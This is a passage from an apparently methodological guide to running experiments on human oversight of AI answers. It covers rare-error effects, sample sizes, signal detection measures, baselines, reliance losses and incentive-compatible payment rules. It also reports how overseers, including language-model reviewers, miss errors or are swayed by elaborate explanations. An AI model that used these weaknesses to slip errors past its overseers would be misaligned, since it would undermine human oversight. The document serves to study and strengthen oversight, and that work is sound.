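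Evidence from slower work with images is mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite a laboratory study of radiologists that found no significant effect of rarity. But *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that a practice's 14 radiologists missed more known cancer cases when researchers added them to the practice's normal work than in a laboratory session where cancers were common. Clinics differ from laboratories in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

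There is less evidence from reading tasks. In a simulated office job, people who each handled 300 emails were more likely to let an attack through when attacks made up 1% of the messages (only three per person) than when they were more common. Dell'Acqua's experiment also had recruiters read text, but it compared whole AI systems and did not isolate the effect of rare errors.

*First Come First Served* (2022) shows that people's attention can vary within a single code review. When a certain bug was in the first file, 34 of 56 programmers found it, compared with 18 of 50 when it was in the last file. The difference for a second bug was smaller and could be due to chance. The experiment didn't vary how common bugs were, but it suggests that experimenters should randomize the order of the answers.

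People probably check text and code less carefully when errors are rare, because they have less incentive to check. None of these studies shows by how much, so an experimenter should not apply Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates to AI answers.

### How many answers and people an experiment needs

At an error rate of 1%, a set of 40 answers contains 0.4 errors on average, and two in three randomly drawn sets contain none. A participant needs to review an average of 1,000 answers to see ten errors, which takes 8 hours and 20 minutes at 30 seconds per answer.

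An experimenter who only needs a group average can give each person fewer errors and recruit more people. As the validation checklist explained, each group needs about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² people for 80% power. The standard deviation depends on how many errors each person sees:

SD² = σ² + (D(1 − D) − σ²)/k

Here D is the average detection rate, σ is how much people's true rates differ and k is the number of errors each person sees. Suppose D is 60%, σ is 15 percentage points and the experimenter wants to detect a difference of 10 points between two groups.

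| Error rate | Errors in 40 answers | People per group, with 40 answers each | Answers needed to see ten errors | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 71 | 40 | 20 minutes |
| 10% | 4 | 123 | 100 | 50 minutes |
| 5% | 2 | 210 | 200 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1% | 0.4 | 960 | 1,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes |

The 1% row is based on two in five people seeing one error and the rest seeing none. The experimenter needs 384 people who see an error, so 960 people in total. The people who see no errors still provide information about false alarms.

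### Ways to study rare errors

Recruiting many people for short sessions can take less total participant time than recruiting a few for long ones. When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, 960 people reviewing 40 answers each spend 320 hours, while 71 people reviewing 1,000 answers each spend 592 hours. Long sessions are less efficient because the experimenter learns less about people in general from ten decisions by one person than from ten decisions by different people. But short sessions cannot show which individuals are good overseers, or how they behave after hours of correct answers. An experimenter who wants to study either should use long sessions, preferably spread over several days as the real work would be.

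Another option is to test several higher error rates, fit a curve, and extrapolate to the lower rate. This would have worked well for Wolfe and colleagues' data. Their miss rates were 7% at 50% prevalence and 16% at 10%. A straight line through those two points, with prevalence on a log scale, predicts a miss rate of 29% at 1% prevalence, close to the actual 30%.

The same method fails badly if people stop checking once errors become too rare. In Lijo's model, the detection rate is 97% at an error rate of 25% and 83% at 5%. A line through those points predicts about 70% at 1%, but the rate in the model is 15%. The experimenter should therefore include at least one group at or near the deployed system's error rate, even if a small budget makes that estimate imprecise.

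Lowering the error rate also weakens the incentive to check. To separate this from the psychological effect of rarity, the experimenter can raise the reward as errors become rarer. If a person who checks a wrong answer has an 80% chance of finding the error, a reward of £0.50 at an error rate of 25% and £2.50 at 5% both make a check worth £0.10 on average. If people still catch a smaller share of errors at 5%, a weaker incentive can't be the reason. This comparison is expensive, since each person in the 5% group could earn up to £100 for 40 answers.

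An error rate of 25% is sensible for a developer who wants to know whether people can recognize a certain kind of error. It gives people a reason to look for errors and requires relatively few participants. An employer who wants to know how many errors get past its reviewers needs to use the error rate they face at work.

### What to tell participants about the error rate

Overseers act on the error rate they expect, which may differ from the true one. If the experimenter doesn't state the rate, some may expect half of the answers to be wrong and others almost none, and their detection rates will reflect those guesses. The effect could be large. Lijo's AI reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the documents when told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, and in none when it knew the true rate.

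In most experiments, participants should know the true error rate for their session. The instructions could say that the computer draws each answer from a large pool in which 25% are wrong. Announcing that exactly 10 of the 40 answers are wrong would let people stop checking after they found the tenth. Quoting the AI's usual error rate of 1% would mislead participants if the experimenter had selected answers so that 25% were wrong.

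Practice items affect expectations too, so they should contain errors at the same rate as the main task. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 people labeled cell images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells. Mixed in with these were other images on which people received feedback. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer can also strengthen the effect of rarity.

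If real reviewers don't know how often their AI fails, an experimenter who wants to imitate their work can leave the error rate unstated and let participants learn it from experience. That takes a long session, because participants can learn little about a 1% error rate from 40 answers. At the end, the experimenter can ask participants how many answers they thought were wrong, which helps show whether they caught few errors because they had a mistaken belief about the AI.

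## Scoring overseers and choosing what to compare them with

In the running example, accepting all 40 answers unread gives an accuracy of 75%. The original overseer, now called A, catches 6 of the 10 errors and wrongly rejects 3 of the 30 right answers, so her accuracy is 82.5%. Overseer B, who is more suspicious, catches 8 errors but wrongly rejects 12 right answers, so her accuracy is 65%, lower than if she had accepted every answer unread.

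An accuracy score counts missed errors and false alarms equally, but they are seldom equally bad. A lawyer who rejects a genuine citation loses a few minutes looking it up again, while one who accepts an invented citation may have to explain it to a judge. A missed error might, for example, be ten times as bad as a false alarm.

| Overseer | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Accuracy | Total cost (miss = 10, false alarm = 1) |
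|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 | 75% | 100 |
| A | 6 of 10 | 3 of 30 | 82.5% | 43 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 12 of 30 | 65% | 32 |
| Rejects everything | 10 of 10 | 30 of 30 | 25% | 30 |

B now does better than A, and far better than accepting everything, but rejecting everything unread would cost 30, slightly less than B's total. A is best when a miss costs between 0.5 and 4.5 times as much as a false alarm, B is best between 4.5 and 9 times, and rejecting everything is best above 9 times. An experimenter should therefore fix the cost ratio before collecting data, and report detection and false alarm rates separately so that readers with other costs can recalculate the scores.

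### Sensitivity and threshold

B might catch more errors because she is better at recognizing them or because she rejects more of everything. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. The research on rare targets takes its terms "sensitivity" and "criterion" from this theory. Wixted's *Signal Detection Theory* (2026) traces the theory to the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, who treated the felt heaviness of a weight as a measurement with random error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker's *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024) proposed applying it to people who oversee AI.

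In this setting, the theory assumes that each AI answer arouses some amount of suspicion in the overseer. Wrong answers arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors look fine and some right answers look odd. She rejects an answer when her suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong and right answers, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold. With H as the detection rate and F as the false alarm rate,

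d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A's rates of 60% and 10% give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of 0.5. B's rates of 80% and 40% give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of −0.3. A positive c means that the overseer leans towards accepting, and a negative c that she leans towards rejecting. On these figures A is better at telling wrong answers from right ones, and B catches more errors only because she rejects more readily. (The sign depends on which response the researcher counts as "yes". Some studies count following the AI's advice, which reverses it.)

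The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out for people working with automated systems. The best c is ln(β)/d′, where β is the number of right answers per wrong answer, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, β is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and A's best c is about −0.8. She would then catch 94% of the errors and reject half of the right answers. This would cut the total cost to 21, compared with B's 32, so an employer should keep A and ask her to be more suspicious.

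A's actual threshold also makes sense given her pay. She earns ten cents per correct decision, so the two mistakes cost her the same amount, which makes β 3 and her best c 0.7. Moving to that threshold would raise her accuracy only from 82.5% to about 83%.

Experiments have found changes in threshold that did not show up in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some of them with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people without AI. People who got help exploring the evidence, but no recommendation, had roughly the same threshold as people working alone.

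*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a larger shift with language models as the overseers. The models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some with planted errors, and caught over 99% of the errors whether or not the recommendation came with an account of how it had been checked. As that account grew more elaborate, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. If only caught errors had been counted, this model would have looked almost perfect throughout. People may react differently to such accounts.

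The formula for d′ assumes that the overseer's suspicion is normally distributed for both wrong and right answers, with the same standard deviation for each (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). If either assumption fails, d′ changes when the overseer merely moves her threshold. Equal standard deviations are doubtful for AI work, since a mixture of blatant and subtle errors probably produces a wider spread of suspicion than right answers do.

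Researchers can test these assumptions with ratings, but not with accept-or-reject decisions. Suppose overseers rate each answer from 1 (certainly right) to 6 (certainly wrong). Each cutoff between two ratings gives a detection rate and a false alarm rate, if answers rated above it count as rejected. Plotting these pairs produces a curve, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious to the overseer than a randomly chosen right one. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. If the assumptions held, A's area would be 0.86 and B's 0.78.

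With only 40 answers each, A's and B's d′ both have a standard error of about 0.5, so the gap between them could easily be due to chance. If an overseer catches all ten errors, d′ can't be computed, because z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the number of answers each count comes from. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this correction to people guessing whether a teammate is an AI. With the correction, a perfect score on the 40 answers gives a d′ of 3.8, but if only 2 of the 40 contained errors, it would give 3.2. Corrected values are therefore not comparable between experiments with different error rates.

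### The comparisons a study needs

The first comparison to make for an overseer's accuracy is with the deferral baseline, the score for accepting everything. This baseline can be hard to beat. Recchia and colleagues found that people who questioned a model were right 71% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. The baseline also rises as errors become rarer. If the AI's error rate fell to 1% and A kept her detection rate of 60% and false alarm rate of 10%, her accuracy would be about 90%, while accepting everything would score 99%.

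When the experimenter has changed what people see, the AI's score on its own is a separate comparison from the deferral baseline. Suppose a model is wrong 2% of the time and the experimenter plants errors until 25% of the answers are wrong. An overseer who scores 85% has beaten the deferral baseline of 75%, which shows that she can find planted errors but not that she would improve on the model's usual 98%. Experimenters should also measure the AI's own score with the most effective prompting method, as in one of Bowman and colleagues' comparisons.

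A third group should answer the same questions without the AI, with the same time and tools. If they do better than people who see the AI's answers, the AI is misleading its overseers. This group also shows how much of a good score comes from what people already knew.

An organization may also want to compare oversight with other ways of using the same people. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer and faked videos. It tested an alternative in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides the cases where they disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.5 percentage points overall, though it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. But when the AI was wrong, the alternative did about 12 points worse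 than advice. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. An organization that mainly worries about the AI's errors could therefore be better off showing people the AI's advice, despite the lower overall accuracy.

### Misplaced reliance and poor discrimination

A score above every baseline does not show how much better the overseer could have done. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) calculate this using the score a perfectly rational person would get if she saw the same information and had to choose between her own first answer and the AI's.

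Guo and colleagues resolve a contradiction in earlier research by separating how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet researchers who counted the mistakes in such experiments often found that most came from accepting wrong advice, and concluded that people relied on the AI too much.

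Suppose the 40 questions in the running example are yes-or-no, and the overseer answers each one before seeing the AI's answer. She gets 24 right and the AI gets 30. They agree on 22 questions, of which 18 are right and 4 wrong. They disagree on the other 18, where the AI is right 12 times and she is right 6 times. The display shows a supporting source for 10 of these 18 AI answers, and all 10 are right. Of the 8 without a source, only 2 are right.

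- The rational baseline is the better of always following the AI and always following herself, which is 30 correct.
- The rational benchmark is the best score attainable from the information shown. A rational person follows the AI on the 10 answers with a source and herself on the other 8, and gets 18 + 10 + 6 = 34. The information is therefore worth 4 extra correct answers.
- The overseer actually follows the AI in 12 of the 18 disagreements, and it is right in 9 of them. She is right in 3 of the 6 where she keeps her own answer. Her total is 18 + 9 + 3 = 30.
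- A rational person who also had to follow the AI 12 times would choose the 10 answers with a source and 2 of the others. She could expect 33.

The overseer lost 4 answers compared with the benchmark. One is reliance loss, which came from following the AI 12 times instead of 10. The other three are discrimination loss, because she followed it on the wrong questions. These losses are 25% and 75% of the 4 available answers. Telling her to trust the AI less would recover at most one answer, whereas teaching her to look for the source could recover all four.

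Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. As the original study had said, participants followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational person would have gained almost nothing from using the participants' judgements. Calculating the benchmark from pilot data would have revealed this problem before the main study.

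The benchmark is harder to calculate for real AI answers than for this example. Every text is different, so treating each one as its own case fits the calculation to chance patterns and makes the benchmark too high. Grouping similar texts makes it too low, and Guo and colleagues use the two figures as bounds. The benchmark also assumes that people only choose between two existing answers. An overseer who can search the web might discover that she and the AI are both wrong, and so score above the benchmark.

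Asking for the overseer's own answer first may also change her behavior. In the data that Berger and colleagues reanalyzed, people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched only 34% of the time when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. Some of this stubbornness may come from having committed to an answer. An experimenter can check this by having a second group review the AI's answers without giving their own first.

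Choosing between the overseer and the AI also cannot help on the four questions that both got wrong. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) proves that whether a person and an AI together can do better than either alone depends on how much their mistakes overlap, as well as on how accurate they are. On several forecasting benchmarks, current models did not meet the conditions for a joint gain, and prompting them to make different mistakes helped little. Experimenters should report how often people and the AI are wrong on the same items.

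### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest manually compiled synthesis of such comparisons, and it covers models up to mid-2023. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

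When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both on average (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One study in the synthesis used the same design for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in both. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI at classifying birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

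These results do not show that oversight is useless. Most of the experiments scored overall accuracy, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very expensive errors. B, for example, is less accurate than the deferral baseline, but her mistakes cost a third as much.

Newer models have not changed the overall pattern. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find experiments on generative AI and extract the results. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 results included a score for the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). The synthesis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which appear long after the models they test. People also checked the agents' work on only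 30 papers for each stage.

The negative average may partly reflect how researchers run these experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 synthesis and found that only 10 had told participants the right answer after each decision. g was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. The difference is uncertain, and no experiment in the set varied feedback directly, so other features of those studies may explain it. If feedback helps, that is another reason to give it only on practice items.

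### Time, confidence and corrections

The time spent on each answer costs money and also gives a clue to effort. Suppose a false alarm costs $1 and a miss $10, so that A's mistakes cost $43. If she earns $30 an hour and spends two minutes on each answer, her time adds $40, bringing the total to $83, not far below the $100 cost of accepting every answer. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people given a simple recommendation took 29 seconds per decision, while those exploring the evidence without one took 48, with no significant difference in accuracy. Reporting accuracy alone would have left out the main practical difference between the two displays.

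Confidence shows whether an organization could send doubtful cases to a second reviewer. That works only if overseers are less sure when they are mistaken. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth. An overseer who puts the chance that an answer is wrong at 80% scores 0.04 if it is wrong and 0.64 if it is right, and lower is better. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The experimenter should ask both before and after the overseer checks. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, online research made participants more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were wrong. (How to pay for honest probabilities is a matter for the payment rule.)

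Asking overseers to point to the error shows which rejections were lucky guesses. The expert notes in *FindTheFlaws* make this possible. Chen and colleagues scored their language models similarly, counting a "right-reason hit" only when the model named the requirement that the recommendation had violated, and 98% of the catches met this standard. The experimenter can also ask overseers for a corrected answer and score it separately.

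Mistakes in correcting answers can cancel much of the benefit of detecting errors. Suppose A has to replace every answer she rejects, and each question has many possible answers. She supplies the right answer for 4 of the 6 errors she caught, and replaces the 3 right answers she rejected with wrong ones. The set began with 30 right answers and ends with 27 + 4 = 31, so her 33 correct decisions produced a net gain of one right answer.

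### Analyzing repeated answers from the same person

If 100 people each judge 10 wrong answers, their 1,000 decisions provide far less information than one decision from each of 1,000 people would, because a careless person tends to do poorly on all ten. If the average detection rate is 60% and people's true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the average is 2.1 points. Treating the decisions as independent gives 1.5 points, which makes chance differences look real too often.

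The simplest sound method is to calculate a detection rate and a false alarm rate for each person, then compare the groups on these rates. This works well when everyone sees the same number of answers of similar difficulty. However, it ignores the uncertainty that comes from using only a few different errors. As with the Python tasks, adding participants cannot reduce that uncertainty. The problem is smaller when both groups see the same errors, because a hard error is hard for both.

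A multilevel model handles people and errors together. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for this approach over calculating a separate d′ for each person. For oversight, the model can take the form

P(reject) = Φ(a + b·W + g·G + h·W·G + person + item)

Here Φ is the normal curve's cumulative probability, the inverse of z. W is +½ for a wrong answer and −½ for a right one, and G is 1 for the group with, say, a new display and 0 for the other. The person and item terms let rejection rates differ between people and between answers. In the group without the new display, b is d′ and −a is c for a typical person and item. The new display changes d′ by h, and a positive g means it makes people readier to reject. The model should also let b vary between people, since they differ in sensitivity as well as in readiness to reject. The model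 gives finite estimates even for people who catch every error, because it estimates each person partly from everyone else's data.

Such models need enough answers per person. Recchia and colleagues planned to include terms for both participant and question, but each participant answered only four questions, and some of the models did not produce stable estimates. They also reported simpler versions without those terms. Experimenters can avoid this problem by first running the planned analysis on simulated data, and by specifying in advance a fallback that still accounts for the grouping, such as one score per person.

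## Payment rules that reward careful and honest checking

Overseers respond to what earns them money, which may not be what the experimenter wants to measure. Economists call a payment rule incentive-compatible if participants earn most by doing or reporting what the experimenter wants to observe. In an oversight experiment, the rule should make it worthwhile for the overseer to read the answers, reject only those she thinks she should reject, and report her true confidence when asked. Several common rules don't encourage at least one of these behaviors.

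### How common rules go wrong

A flat fee rewards speed. An overseer who gets $5 for the session and may leave when she finishes earns $3.75 an hour if she checks carefully for 80 minutes, but $60 an hour if she accepts all 40 answers in five minutes.

Paying for each error caught rewards people for rejecting everything. At 50 cents per wrong answer rejected, A earns $3.00 for her 6 catches and B earns $4.00 for her 8. Someone who rejects all 40 answers without reading them earns $5.00.

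An experimenter without an answer key might pay for agreement instead. If overseers earn 10 cents whenever they agree with the AI, they give up 10 cents each time they reject a wrong answer. Paying them to agree with each other discourages them from reporting subtle errors, which are the most valuable to catch. Suppose an overseer earns 10 cents for matching another overseer's verdict, and others catch 90% of obvious errors but only 30% of subtle ones. If she finds a subtle error, she earns an average of 3 cents for rejecting the answer and 7 cents for accepting it.

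A threshold bonus motivates only people near the threshold. Suppose an overseer gets $4 if at least 36 of her 40 decisions are correct. Overseer A, with her usual detection and false alarm rates, would succeed only about 13% of the time, so she might not bother to try. An expert who never makes a mistake and knows that 10 answers are wrong can stop checking once she has found six errors and let the other four through. On average, she will stop after 22 answers. Most of the slider workers who were free to leave did much the same, stopping at the 50th screen, where their bonus was secure.

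| Payment rule | Accepts everything | A | B | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 flat fee | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 50 cents per error caught | $0 | $3.00 | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| 10 cents per agreement with the AI | $4.00 | $3.10 | $2.00 | $0 |
| $4 bonus for 36 correct decisions | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10 cents per correct decision | $3.00 | $3.30 | $2.60 | $1.00 |
| 50 cents per error caught, 5 cents per right answer accepted | $1.50 | $4.35 | $4.90 | $5.00 |

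### Matching pay to the cost of mistakes

The last rule in the table suits a job in which a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. An overseer forgoes 50 cents when she misses an error and 5 cents when she rejects a right answer. Because the rule has no penalties, she can't end up owing money. It also gives A a reason to become more suspicious. She would earn about $5.45 at the best threshold for these costs, calculated earlier.

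But she could earn $5.00 by rejecting everything unread, so checking carefully earns her only 45 cents more. This isn't a flaw in the rule, because rejecting unchecked answers makes sense when a quarter of the answers are wrong and misses are this expensive. An experimenter who wants people to check has to make checking pay better than both accepting everything and rejecting everything.

Let M be the reward for catching an error, F the reward for accepting a right answer, p the error rate and λ the cost of a check that always leads to the right decision. An overseer earns (1 − p)F per answer on average if she accepts everything unread, and pM if she rejects everything unread. If she checks, she earns pM + (1 − p)F − λ. Checking is therefore her best choice only if

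pM > λ and (1 − p)F > λ

For someone who values her time at $12 an hour, a two-minute check costs 40 cents. At an error rate of 25%, M must be at least $1.60 and F at least 53 cents. At those minimums, an overseer who makes no mistakes earns $32 for the 40 answers. If M and F had to be equal, each would have to be $1.60, and the same work would cost the experimenter $64. If M had to be ten times F, the cost would be about $69.

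The cheapest way to get people to check is therefore to set the two rewards so that accepting everything pays the same as rejecting everything. At an error rate of 25%, M must be three times F. This ratio suits a developer who wants to know whether people can recognize an error. An employer who wants to know which errors its reviewers would accept should keep the ratio that matches its own costs, because the ratio affects how readily people reject answers.

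Paying more for catches also helps when errors are rare. At an error rate of 1%, M must be at least $40, but F can be about 40 cents, so the average cost stays near 80 cents per answer. Yin and colleagues' proof that pay must rise without limit doesn't apply, because it covers rules that depend only on the final answers, and this rule also depends on whether the AI was wrong. The drawback is that two in three people who review 40 answers will see no errors, while the rest will have a chance to earn $40 or more.

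### Paying for every decision or for one

A payment rule that works for one decision can fail when the experimenter pays for several. *Incentives in Experiments* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2014) calls an experiment incentive-compatible if participants choose what they really prefer in each decision. They have no reason to do otherwise when there is a single paid decision, but when there are several, they may choose options that go well together. Ohio State University gives the example of someone who dislikes risk and chooses several times between a safe treasury bill and a risky stock. If she receives everything she chooses, she might pick the stock every time because a collection of different stocks is fairly safe, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that she likes risk.

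Overseers can hedge too. Suppose ten of the 40 answers rely on the same report, which the overseer thinks is 60% likely to be genuine. All ten are right if the report is genuine and wrong if it isn't. At 10 cents per correct decision, accepting all ten gives her a 60% chance of $1 and a 40% chance of nothing. Accepting five and rejecting five earns her 50 cents for certain. If she is cautious, she may prefer the certain 50 cents, and the experimenter will then record five rejections of answers she thought were probably right.

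The usual solution is to pay for one decision chosen at random. The overseer gets $4 if that decision is correct, instead of 10 cents for each correct decision out of 40. If the draw falls on one of the ten related answers, she has a 60% chance of winning if she accepted them all and a 50% chance if she split them, so she no longer has a reason to split them. Each correct decision still earns her 10 cents on average, so a check is worth as much as before.

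Azrieli and colleagues proved that this method is essentially the only incentive-compatible one if the experimenter assumes nothing about participants except monotonicity, meaning that they never choose a gamble when another is better in every respect. The method is incentive compatible because each choice matters only if it is drawn for payment. If a participant chooses anything but her favorite option, she gets a worse result when that choice is drawn and the same result otherwise. Paying for every decision requires a different assumption, that a participant values her favorite options together at least as much as any other set of choices she could make.

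Monotonicity can fail when people don't know the odds. Suppose the overseer has no idea whether the report is genuine and dislikes unknown odds (ambiguity aversion). If she accepts five answers and rejects five, the random draw gives her an even chance of winning whether or not the report is genuine. *Randomize at your own Risk* found that about half of ambiguity-averse participants treated their choices as a single problem in this way, while the other half considered each choice separately.

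Random payment also depends more on luck. Overseer A decides correctly 82.5% of the time, so she has a 17.5% chance of earning no bonus after more than an hour of work. When the answers are unrelated and each is worth a few cents, an overseer gains very little by hedging, and paying for every decision is simpler to explain. Random payment is better when answers share a source or a few decisions carry large rewards.

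When overseers both judge an answer and state their confidence in it, it is better to pay for only one of the two responses, drawn at random. If both pay, an overseer can accept an answer and then report that it is probably wrong, so that she earns something whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Paying for honest probabilities

Paying an overseer in proportion to her stated confidence encourages her to exaggerate it. Suppose she reports a probability q that an answer is wrong and receives q dollars if it is wrong and 1 − q dollars if it is right. If she believes the probability is 70%, an honest report earns her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 cents on average, while reporting 100% earns her an average of 70 cents. Under this linear rule, anyone who thinks an answer is more likely wrong than right earns the most on average by reporting 100%.

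The quadratic scoring rule solves this problem by paying 1 minus the squared error, which is 1 minus the Brier score. The overseer receives 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if the answer is wrong and 1 − q² dollars if it is right. If she believes the probability is p, her average payment is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p + 2pq − q²

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 2p − 2q, which is positive below p and negative above it. Her best report is therefore q = p. Rearranging the expression shows what dishonesty costs her:

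average payment = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on her report, so she loses the square of the distance between her report and her belief.

| Report when the true belief is 70% | Payment if the answer is wrong | Payment if it is right | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 |
| 80% | $0.96 | $0.36 | $0.78 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0 | $0.70 |

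With a $1 bonus, an overseer whose report is off by 10 percentage points loses only a cent on average, so small distortions cost almost nothing. The loss grows in proportion to the bonus, but even with a $10 bonus, reporting 80% instead of 70% costs the overseer only 10 cents.

The table also shows why cautious people may not report honestly. A report of 50% guarantees 75 cents, while an honest report averages 79 cents but might pay only 51. If the overseer considers only this payment and values money by its square root, a common way to model risk aversion, her best report is about 65%. The experimenter cannot tell whether the lower report reflects this caution or real doubt.

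Hossain and Okui proposed a remedy in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). The computer calculates the squared error of the participant's report and draws a random number between 0 and 1. She wins a fixed prize if her squared error is smaller than that number, so a more accurate report raises her chance of winning instead of the amount she wins. With a true belief of 70%, an honest report gives a 79% chance of the prize and a report of 50% gives 75%. Because she either wins the prize or doesn't, her attitude to risk no longer matters, as long as she prefers a higher chance of winning. Hossain and Okui had each participant use both rules and found that reports were more accurate under the binarized one. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, obtained the same result when different people used each rule.

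### When explaining the incentives backfires

The binarized rule is incentive-compatible in theory, but Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* that participants often misreport under it. The researchers told students the probability that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that probability for a chance to win $8. Since the students knew the right answer, any other number was a false report.

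All the students heard that honest reporting gave them the best chance of winning. One group of 60 also saw how each possible report would affect their chances, and 41.5% of their reports were false. In another group of 60, who did not see these figures, 21.7% were false. The gap was wider when the probability was not 50% (52.8% against 20.3%), and the students who saw the figures tended to move their reports towards 50%.

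A false report can be tempting because the gain looks much larger than the loss. If the probability of red is 99%, reporting 89% raises the chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the urn is blue, and lowers it only from 99.99% to 98.79% if the urn is red. But the urn is blue only 1% of the time. When participants had a calculator that combined the two chances into one, false reports fell to 32.5%. In another group, who learned the chances only from feedback after each round, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Risk aversion did not predict who misreported.

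This bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated Niederle and Vesterlund's experiment on competition, in which men had been more overconfident than women. They found the same difference when participants did not see the details of the incentives, but not when they did. In an oversight experiment, the same bias would make overconfident people look more cautious. If an overseer thinks an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong but reports 30%, and the answer is wrong, her Brier score improves from 0.81 to 0.49.

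Later studies differ on how serious the problem is. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the pull towards 50%, but it reanalyzed the original data, so it adds no independent evidence. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the binarized rule took online participants more time and effort and produced larger errors than asking them without payment.

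Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, got better results from the binarized rule. They asked students for the chance of drawing a red marble from a jar in which 12 of the 20 marbles were red. Of the students paid by this rule, 96.6% answered correctly, and 84.8% did so when asked about a coin flip. Healy and Kagel also had pairs of students agree on answers by chat, so that they could read the students' reasoning. Only 8 of the 61 pairs using the binarized rule ever departed from a belief they had stated. Healy and Kagel suspect that the screen used by Danz and colleagues contributed to the false reports, since participants clicked on a slider instead of typing a number. However, the right answers to the marble and coin questions were 60% and 50%, so a pull towards the middle could have shifted reports only slightly.

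Students also answered under the linear rule, which rewards people for claiming certainty, without being told which report would pay best. On the marble question, 89.8% still gave the honest answer. Many people apparently report what they believe unless information on the screen leads them to report something else.

Healy and Kagel recommend a price list instead of the binarized rule. Each row offers a choice between winning the prize if the AI answer is wrong and winning it with a stated probability, which rises from 1% to 100% down the list. The computer picks one row and carries out the participant's choice. Someone who believes the answer is 70% likely to be wrong should switch to the stated probability at about 70%. The list works for anyone who picks the better option in each row, whereas the binarized rule requires people to combine two chances correctly. But the list penalizes misreporting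 even less than the binarized rule does. Switching at 80% instead of 70% lowers the overall chance of winning by only half a percentage point, compared with one point under the binarized rule.

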